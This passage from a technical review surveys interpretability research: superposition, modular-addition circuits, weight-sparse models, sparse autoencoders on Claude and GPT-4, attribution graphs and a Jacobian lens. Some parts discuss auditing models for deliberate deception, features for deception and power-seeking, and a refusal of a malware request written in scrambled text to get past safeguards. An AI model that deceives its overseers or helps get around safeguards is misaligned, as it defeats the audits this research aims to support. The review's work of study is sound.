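The pentagon also shows how interference can make absent features look active. If each direction has length 1, neighbouring directions, which are 72 degrees apart, overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, and directions two places apart overlap by −0.81. When only feature 1 is active, at full strength, features 2 and 5 each score 0.31 although they are absent. Adding a small negative constant to each score can remove these false signals. But if features 1 and 3 are both active at full strength, each scores 1 − 0.81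 = 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, has the highest score, 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. Such errors add little to the training loss because sparse features are rarely active together.

The number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in a space. But a network that represents features as directions also has to recover them, and a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals, suggests that the number of features it can use grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The ratio of usable features to dimensions rises as features get rarer.

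Networks can also compute with features stored this way. In another experiment, a network with 40 neurons was trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each neuron responded to only one feature when the features were always active, but to many when each feature was active one time in a thousand.

One way to show that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone is to list all its features and check what they do, but superposition makes the list hard to obtain, especially for rare features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that safety-critical features may require cleaner directions. But training assigns directions according to how much each feature improves the model's outputs, so a rare feature that is critical to safety could still overlap with many others.

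Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, so these are reliable for toy models but less certain to apply to real ones. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are probably rarer, as their theory predicts. But *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which such neurons arose instead from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activations, so finding them is only weak evidence of superposition.

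Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would fade, hold steady or increase as models grew. They saw three ways to deal with it: train models without it, find the feature directions after training (the approach behind sparse autoencoders), or combine the two. They thought all three would work on toy models but would be very difficult to apply to large language models.

### Addition by rotation

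Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, said they had fully reverse-engineered how small transformers do modular addition. This is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. The networks had learned to turn each number into an angle on a circle and add the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Together they make 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, which is 3 o'clock. A network can combine the angles by multiplying and adding their sines and cosines:

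$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

One circle would be enough in principle, but it separates neighbouring answers poorly. If 113 numbers are spread around it and each possible answer scores the cosine of its angle from the correct one, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998. On a second circle, where each step covers 40/113 of a full turn, the neighbour scores −0.61. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the correct answer and 0.39 for its neighbour, which are easy to tell apart. Each circle corresponds to one frequency, and the frequencies used here, 1 and 40, are only illustrations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the networks in the original study used three to eight frequencies.

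Nanda and colleagues checked their account by examining the network's weights and activations and by removing particular frequencies. They then used it to study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, and seemingly suddenly, answers new examples correctly. Because they knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. The algorithm formed gradually before the sudden improvement, and the network later discarded what it had memorised. Test scores alone would not have revealed this.

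However, the task uses only 113 numbers, so researchers can try all 113² = 12,769 possible questions. Nobody can do that with a language model. It is also not obvious how to guess an algorithm like this in advance. Sharkey and colleagues note that a person might add by carrying digits, and that researchers understood the network's strategy only in retrospect.

Networks that learned modular multiplication looked harder to interpret than those that learned addition, because they seemed to need every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to researchers' use of a mathematical tool suited to addition. With a tool suited to multiplication, the pattern became simple. The networks use exponents to turn multiplication into addition. For example, if numbers wrap around at 7, then 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. This is encouraging, because a network that looks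 inscrutable may be doing something simple. But the result came three years after the one for addition, even though the task can be stated in one line.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* describes earlier findings that different training settings produce different circuits for the same addition task, and that simple MLPs use far more frequencies than transformers. The paper argues for a shared algorithm at a more abstract level. Both findings fit the weak version of universality better than the strong one.

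### Circuits in language models

GPT-2 small was a more realistic test than the modular addition networks because it had learned from ordinary text. But the account of modular addition covers everything those networks were trained to do, while Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing "Mary" over "John" covers only one sentence pattern. Their completeness check also showed that the circuit is an incomplete account of that pattern. The circuit's parts are whole attention heads, which Sharkey and colleagues point out can be polysemantic, as neurons can.

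In 2023 Lieberum and colleagues examined whether circuit analysis scales by studying how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. This was an early test of applying the method to a large model, but a single skill provides little evidence about coverage. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) lists the work with the GPT-2 study among attempts to find circuits directly in dense models, whose weights are almost all nonzero.

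Dense models are also hard to interpret because, if features overlap, the weights can appear to connect features that have nothing useful to do with each other. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such weights a central issue for explaining a model in general and not just its behaviour on one example. They studied attribution graphs, which deal with one prompt at a time, mainly to avoid these weights.

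### Training models to be easier to read

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) announced an attempt to train models with less tangled circuits from the start. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

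They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still gave the right continuation a probability of roughly 86% with everything outside it held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the model badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

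One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit had nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another distinguished single from double, and an attention head copied that information to the end of the string. This description is much more detailed than a list of attention heads.

Gao and colleagues used their explanation of another circuit to predict a surprising failure. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. The same two brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05, so it closes just one. Gao and colleagues found that long lists did cause this error in the full model, and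 also in dense models of similar ability. This is unusually good evidence for the explanation, because they used it to predict the failure before confirming it.

However, they examined only three circuits by hand and chose them for their apparent simplicity. Each took a researcher about a day. The circuits for harder tasks still contained neurons with several meanings, and the explanations did not meet the strictest tests of faithfulness. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later supported the basic approach, finding that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted one by one, far more than in dense models.

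The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At that ratio, matching a dense model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Better software could narrow the gap but probably not close it, because AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights in sparse models are scattered. Making the weights sparser in a model of fixed size also makes its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They concluded that it would be "infeasible" to use the method to fully interpret frontier models or to train interpretable ones from scratch.

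Understanding a sparse model also doesn't explain an existing dense model, since the two may work differently. To connect them, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A second test on a different task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary and come from a four-layer model.

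Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as the 2020 model GPT-3 and search them for patterns that also occur in frontier models. They also suggest using bridges to study a frontier model on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. Either approach could be useful without fully explaining a frontier model. But they acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case more efficient sparse training would not be enough.

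## Sparse features extracted from production models

Training a frontier model with sparse weights would cost far too much, so researchers who want to explain one usually have to look for features in the finished model. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few features at a time.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

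A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a list of weights and $c_i$ is a constant. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some degree. The second layer, the decoder, stores a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ for each feature, and researchers call these directions a dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds the results to a constant vector to get the rebuilt activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

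The dictionary usually has many more directions than $\mathbf{x}$ has numbers, so there are many ways to rebuild the same vector. Training favours the ones with little total feature activity, by minimising

$$L = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the activations smaller and the directions longer. It would be more natural to penalise the number of active features. But that number changes in jumps, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out, and training works by small adjustments.

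For example, suppose each activation vector has two numbers, the constants are all zero, and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder weights for the three features are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the activation vector (3, 4), the encoder computes 3 − 4 = −1, −6 + 4 = −2 and 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Only the third feature is active, and the decoder reproduces the vector exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the loss is 0.2 × 5 = 1. The first two features could also reproduce the vector exactly, with activations of 3 and 4, but the loss would be 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. Training therefore favours the description that uses one feature.

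The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. If the third feature's activation falls from 5 to 4.9, the squared error rises to 0.01 but the penalty falls to 0.98, and the total of 0.99 is lower than before. Autoencoders trained this way therefore underestimate how active their features are. Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this by splitting the encoder into a part that determines which features are active and a part that determines how strongly, and penalising only the first. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, their version needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction. People who rated random features from both versions found them about equally interpretable.

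Gao and colleagues used a simpler fix on GPT-4. Their encoder keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty.

Researchers train an autoencoder without specifying which features it should find. They then work out what each feature represents, mostly by reading the passages where it is most active.

### From one layer to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations from the one-layer model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken and colleagues chose sparse autoencoders, a fairly weak method, over more powerful ones partly because a powerful algorithm might recover features that the network itself can't access. An encoder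 resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at reading overlapping features. They also found that more training data made the features seem sharper, which was a reason to expect larger runs to help.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that in 2023 there was serious concern that the method would not scale to the best models. Eight months after the study of the one-layer model, they reported applying the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, or fewer than one in 100,000 of the features in the largest autoencoder. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

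Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column below gives the number of features that were not dead.

| Model | Features in dictionary | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
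| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

Gao and colleagues reduced the number of dead features in their GPT-4 dictionary in two ways. They initialized each feature's encoder weights to match its direction, and they added a loss term that trains dead features on the remaining error. As a result, their dictionary was half the size of the largest one for Claude but had more live features. But they acknowledged that many randomly sampled activations of GPT-4's features did not yet fit a single meaning. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* adds that there was no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid.

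Outsiders can't repeat either study in full, since Anthropic and OpenAI keep these models' weights private. Google DeepMind made scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models one of its interpretability team's two main goals, and in 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, whose weights are public. Gemma Scope covers many layers, while the studies of Claude and GPT-4 each covered only one. Gemma 2 models are much smaller than frontier models, so Gemma Scope is more useful for checking the method than for showing how far it scales.

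### Evidence that the features affect behaviour

A feature that looks meaningful in a list of examples may not match its label elsewhere. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a check on four features with simple interpretations. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, graded about 1,000 passages for each feature on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations nearly always matched the label, while weak ones often did not. The researchers found it much harder to measure how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present. That reliability determines how many cases a feature would miss if it were used as an alarm.

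Most of the features did not closely match any single neuron in an earlier layer, and 82% of a random sample had no correlation above 0.3 with any such neuron. In a comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons, the features were significantly more interpretable on average.

One feature was active on errors in computer code. It responded to a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs. When the researchers amplified it on correct code, Claude produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

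Another feature was active on functions that add numbers, including a function that did so only by calling another one. When the researchers amplified the feature while Claude worked out the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs. A feature that only tracked the word "add" would be unlikely to have this effect.

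These experiments set features to three to five times the highest activation normally seen, and up to ten times for the Golden Gate Bridge. They show that a direction *can* change behaviour in the expected way, but not that the model ordinarily uses it that way. Removing a feature that is active at its natural strength is a better test. In one example, Claude had to continue the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" with "sad" or "happy". The researchers turned off each active feature in turn and measured the effect on that choice. The features for wanting to be alone and for sadness had the largest effects, and a person might expect both to be involved.

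Steering did not always work as well for other teams. Google DeepMind reported that vectors built from sparse features sometimes steered a model better than existing steering vectors, but that it sometimes struggled to get this improvement.

Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. They warned against reading much into this, because a model can represent lying without telling lies. Any large collection of human writing used to train a model will include descriptions of lying. It would be more useful to know when such features become active, but finding out takes many more experiments.

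### The coverage calculation

Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. That gives a coverage of about

$$\frac{30\text{ million}}{1\text{ billion}} = 3\%$$

Both figures are rough. The first seems to count every feature in the largest dictionary, but only about 12 million of them were live, which is 1.2% of a billion. The second is a guess, and the share would be even smaller if the true number is several billion. OpenAI thought a full map of frontier models might need "billions or trillions of features".

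That figure is compatible with the same dictionary explaining at least 65% of the variance, because common features are active much more often than rare ones. Similarly, someone who knows the few thousand most common English words can read most of a page but knows only a small fraction of all English words.

Comparing the number of features with the number of concepts is also imprecise, because several features may divide up one concept, and a few features together may represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City.

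*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports more direct evidence that features were missing. Claude could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They also checked hundreds of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often its name appeared in the training text. For a dictionary with $N$ live features, the cutoff was roughly one mention per $N$ tokens. A dictionary would therefore need about a billion live features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

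The computing power needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of data, and the researchers thought the data might have to grow in proportion to the number of features. If so, going from 12 million live features to a billion, an 83-fold increase, would take 83², or about 7,000, times as much computing power. Gao and colleagues found that for autoencoders trained on GPT-4, the data needed grew only in proportion to the number of features to the power 0.65. That would lower the multiple to about 1,500, but they expected the trend to break down at some point. Both multiples are crude extrapolations for a single layer.

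Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training Claude had, and said the field needed far more efficient algorithms. Their work therefore supports the sceptics on coverage more than its engineering success might suggest.

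### Known faults

Autoencoders miss more than rare concepts. They left up to 35% of the variance in Claude's middle layer unexplained, and nobody knows how much of that variance matters. Some of it could be noise. When Gao and colleagues fitted curves to their results, the error seemed to level off above zero however large the dictionary became, and they thought unstructured noise might explain this. But GPT-4 predicted text much worse when it ran on the reconstructions, so at least some of what the autoencoder lost was useful to the model.

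Another problem is that the features depend on the size of the dictionary. Claude's smallest dictionary had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific, a pattern called feature splitting. If a small dictionary has one feature for dishonesty and a large one has fifty, it isn't clear which dictionary describes the units that the model uses. Leask and colleagues give their conclusion on this point in the title of a 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which Korznikov and colleagues cite.

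Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied in *A Is for Absorption* (2025), is harder to notice. A general feature stays off in cases that a more specific feature covers. The worked example shows why the sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose (1, 0) stands for cities in general and (0, 1) for whatever distinguishes San Francisco from other cities. When the text mentions San Francisco, the activation is (3, 4), and an accurate description would have both features active. But the penalty is smaller if the autoencoder uses the third direction, which combines the two, and leaves the city feature off. Someone who used the city feature to find every mention of a city would then miss San Francisco. A feature for deception could have similar gaps, and a list of its strongest activations wouldn't reveal them.

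Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that the features an autoencoder learns also depend on the random starting point (seed) of its training, even when the data is the same. If autoencoders simply discovered features already in the model, two runs should find mostly the same ones. Each run might find a different sample of a very large number of real features, which would explain differences among rare features, but both runs should still find the common ones.

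Heap and colleagues (2025) reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* that sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features even from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Some of the apparent meaning must therefore come from patterns in the text, which survive in the activations of any network that processes it. The result shows that an interpretable feature isn't necessarily something the model learned. Some saliency maps failed the same kind of check.

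Besides their partly restricted autoencoders, Korznikov and colleagues trained some whose dictionary directions stayed completely random, so that only the encoder could adapt. On the small open model Gemma 2 2B, one of these explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal autoencoder. In a test of changing one fact about a city without changing others, random directions scored about 0.6 and learned ones about 0.73. But in a test of how well a single feature could identify a concept such as a person's profession, both scored 0.70 at one setting, probably because some of the tens of thousands of random features will match almost any concept by chance.

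### Replies from defenders

The comparison with random dictionaries gives defenders of sparse autoencoders some support, because learned directions were clearly better than random ones for reconstruction and for editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

Their artificial data also suggests that design matters a great deal. In the easiest version, every feature was equally common and the dictionary had exactly the right size. One popular design came close to only 3 of the 3,200 true features, while the design that Gao and colleagues used on GPT-4 recovered 99.9% of them. But with more realistic frequencies, even the better design missed more than half. Better designs can fix some of these faults, but probably won't remove the bias towards common features by themselves.

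A different reply is that features can be useful without being the model's true units, just as two maps can divide up a city differently without either being wrong. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are just a convenient description. The reply works well for someone who wants to steer a model or form hypotheses about it. It is much weaker for an auditor, who needs to know that a concept is absent when its feature is inactive.

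Templeton and colleagues' main argument for the method was that it can find things nobody thought to look for. Their example was a small network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers had first looked for features meaning "black has a piece here" and "white has a piece here", but the network represented the pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent. To train a probe, researchers must first guess the concept, and a wrong guess can make them miss a simple representation. An autoencoder needs no such guess, and a single training run produces millions of features for later use. Despite this advantage, the features may not do better than a probe when the concept is already known.

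### Which tests sparse features have passed

Sparse autoencoders extracted features from one layer each of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, which showed that the method can be applied to production models. They missed many rare concepts in both models, and nobody knows the total number of features in either.

The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. The interventions on Claude are good evidence for a handful of individual features, such as the one for code errors, but those features are not a representative sample. GPT-4's loss of performance shows that its dictionary as a whole did not adequately replace the activations. Templeton and colleagues also did not establish that their features were useful, because they compared them with probes in only a few cases and built each probe from a few examples. Autoencoders often did badly in later comparisons on practical tasks. An auditor can't rely on the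 features without being able to tell whether a feature is off because the concept is absent or because another feature has absorbed it.

Both models are far behind the frontier of 2026. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still lists dead features, duplicates, splitting, absorption and instability across random seeds among the method's faults. Even a complete dictionary for one layer would not show how its features combine to produce an answer. Templeton and colleagues suspected that large models spread many features across several layers, which an autoencoder trained on a single layer can't fully separate.

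## Tracing the steps of a computation in production models

A dictionary of features lists things a model may be representing but doesn't show how the model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on attribution graphs, which diagram how features influenced one another on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* explains the method, mostly using a small 18-layer model, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* calls Haiku a frontier model, but it was one of Anthropic's smaller production models and not the most capable model of its day.

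### Replacing the MLPs

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in a model, so it doesn't show what the next MLP will do with them. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using only a few active features. Researchers can use it in place of the MLP to trace a feature's effects without working out what the MLP's neurons do.

Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

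$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

where $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ lists the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, and $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the directions that those features add to the output at layer $\ell$.

The cross-layer design makes the graphs shorter, because models often strengthen the same concept over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer, but it hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If the original model has that loop too, the shorter graph is less faithful.

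Researchers build a "replacement model" by substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only fairly hard prompts, where the original's prediction was correct but had less than 80% confidence. On Haiku, a transcoder with three times as many features (30 million) had a higher reconstruction error, 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the best one on the small model.

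### Building and pruning a graph

A replacement model that agrees with the original half the time can't be trusted to explain a particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add "error nodes", which supply the difference between the real MLP outputs and the predicted ones, and fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is right. The error nodes influence features in the graph, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they came from.

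With attention fixed (and the model's rescaling steps fixed too), the direct effects of features on one another simply add up. The effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a Texas feature, so it contributes 2. Another feature contributes −0.6 and an error node contributes 0.3. The Texas feature then receives 1.7 in total, of which 0.3 is unexplained. (These numbers are invented.)

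Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program deletes the nodes and connections that have little influence on the answer. In one graph, the default setting left 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70, meaning features still in the graph accounted for about 70% of the input to the important nodes, and the rest came from errors or deleted nodes. Keeping 236 nodes raised the score to 0.87.

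People then label the features and group similar ones by hand. For example, when the small model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different contexts. The researchers treated them as one, because all that mattered was that the word starts with D. None of the methods they tried for automating the grouping was good enough.

### Dallas, rabbits and sums

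Haiku's graph for the Dallas question showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and added California features taken from a similar prompt. Haiku then output "Sacramento". The swap should not have had this effect if the model relied only on a stored association between Dallas and Austin, so the result is good evidence that Texas was a real intermediate step.

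The researchers also tested the planned rhyme in the couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Haiku started the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they added "green", it wrote one ending in "green". Haiku therefore chose a target word in advance and wrote towards it.

The arithmetic results were less tidy. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one path to work out the last digit and others to estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph showed which parts mattered but not exactly how they combine.

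These interventions are a fairly lenient test of faithfulness. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, often reversing their activations instead of setting them to zero. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. A successful intervention shows that the features push the answer in the expected direction, but it doesn't show that every connection in the graph is correct.

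*Circuit Tracing* also describes broader checks. The graphs' influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of disabling one feature on another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the researchers made the same changes in the corrected replacement and in the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over later layers. Larger transcoders gave better reconstructions but didn't fix this, and faithfulness may even have fallen slightly as they grew.

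### What the graphs leave out

The largest gap in the graphs is that they don't explain attention. They show what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. For example, Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by choosing "B", the option for 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature for text following "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model knew that option B was right. The researchers found many prompts on which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

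Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add these explanations to the graphs. This addresses the gap directly but gives people more to interpret.

Error nodes can also hide the interesting part of a computation. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled text, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the cause of the refusal. This is a particular problem for safety work, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts.

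The graphs normally include only active features, but sometimes a model gives an answer because a feature was inactive. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. To explain why it made up a fact about someone, researchers may need to know why those features were inactive. Researchers found the features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but this method only works if someone already suspects which comparison to make.

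*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts tried, so its published examples are more successful than is typical. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and *Circuit Tracing* says understanding one takes "considerable time and effort". Casper's 2023 complaints about hand-picked examples and expert labour therefore still apply, although these examples come from a production model rather than a toy one.

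Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that lets other researchers test the method on models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, later presented replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic researchers also took part, so this work was not fully independent.

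### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described a much less resource-intensive way to look for intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) wanted to find what a model could put into words, even if it wasn't about to say it. Their "Jacobian lens" turns an activation vector from a middle layer into a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model say, immediately or later.

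To build it, they ran 1,000 short passages through the model and measured how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers in the two vectors. They averaged the tables over passages and positions:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

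Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is either $t$ or a later position. To read a new activation, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual final step, which converts a vector into scores for words.

A simplified example with one activation shows how the averaging works. Suppose that raising the activation by 0.1 raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 in one passage and by 0.1 in another. The rates are 3 and 1, so the average is 2. If the activation is 1.5 on a new prompt, the lens gives "spider" a score of 3. Averaging removes much of what is specific to one passage and keeps the model's general tendency to say the word.

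An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies the model's final step to middle layers. It works well near the end of the model but often produces nonsense in earlier layers. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's output, so it tends to show the final answer rather than the intermediate steps. On a question whose answer was "red", the new lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens gave "red" almost from the start.

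The new lens needs one table per layer, which researchers compute once for each model. After that, each reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer, and nobody has to label features. This makes the lens much easier to use than attribution graphs, but its output is a list of words, which shows only which concepts are present, not how the model connects them.

Most of the results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers repeated the main ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and did some analyses on Opus 4.6.

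### Whether the model uses the words in the lens

At any point, around 25 word directions are noticeably active. The researchers use "J-space" to mean the set of activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions. The J-space part of an activation never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions could explain.

The small part inside the J-space can still strongly affect answers. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" before Sonnet 4.5 answered "8". When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". They made similar swaps on 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed as predicted 54% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so the method showed no sign of getting worse on the larger models.

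Swapping these directions could be expected to change the model's words, since the directions were chosen for their effect on words. The spider direction might also contain a trace of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without involving any reasoning. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer itself. The intermediate swaps took effect at earlier layers, as expected if the model identifies the animal first and then recalls its number of legs.

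They also represented each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They split each average into a J-space part, which held about 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 cases. Swapping only the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when they also prevented the J-space part from changing in response. This is strong evidence that the J-space matters for these questions and doesn't merely reflect computation done elsewhere.

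The results were weaker in tests of whether many different computations use the same direction. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a swap of France for China that correctly changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. But of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 produced the expected answer, rising to 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. Country swaps worked best, and number swaps worked poorly. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

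### Abilities lost and kept

The researchers also tried removing much of the J-space by deleting the ten most active word directions at each position in the text, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to output next, to avoid simply blocking its answer. Anthropic describes this in its summary as deleting the J-space "entirely", which overstates what the researchers did.

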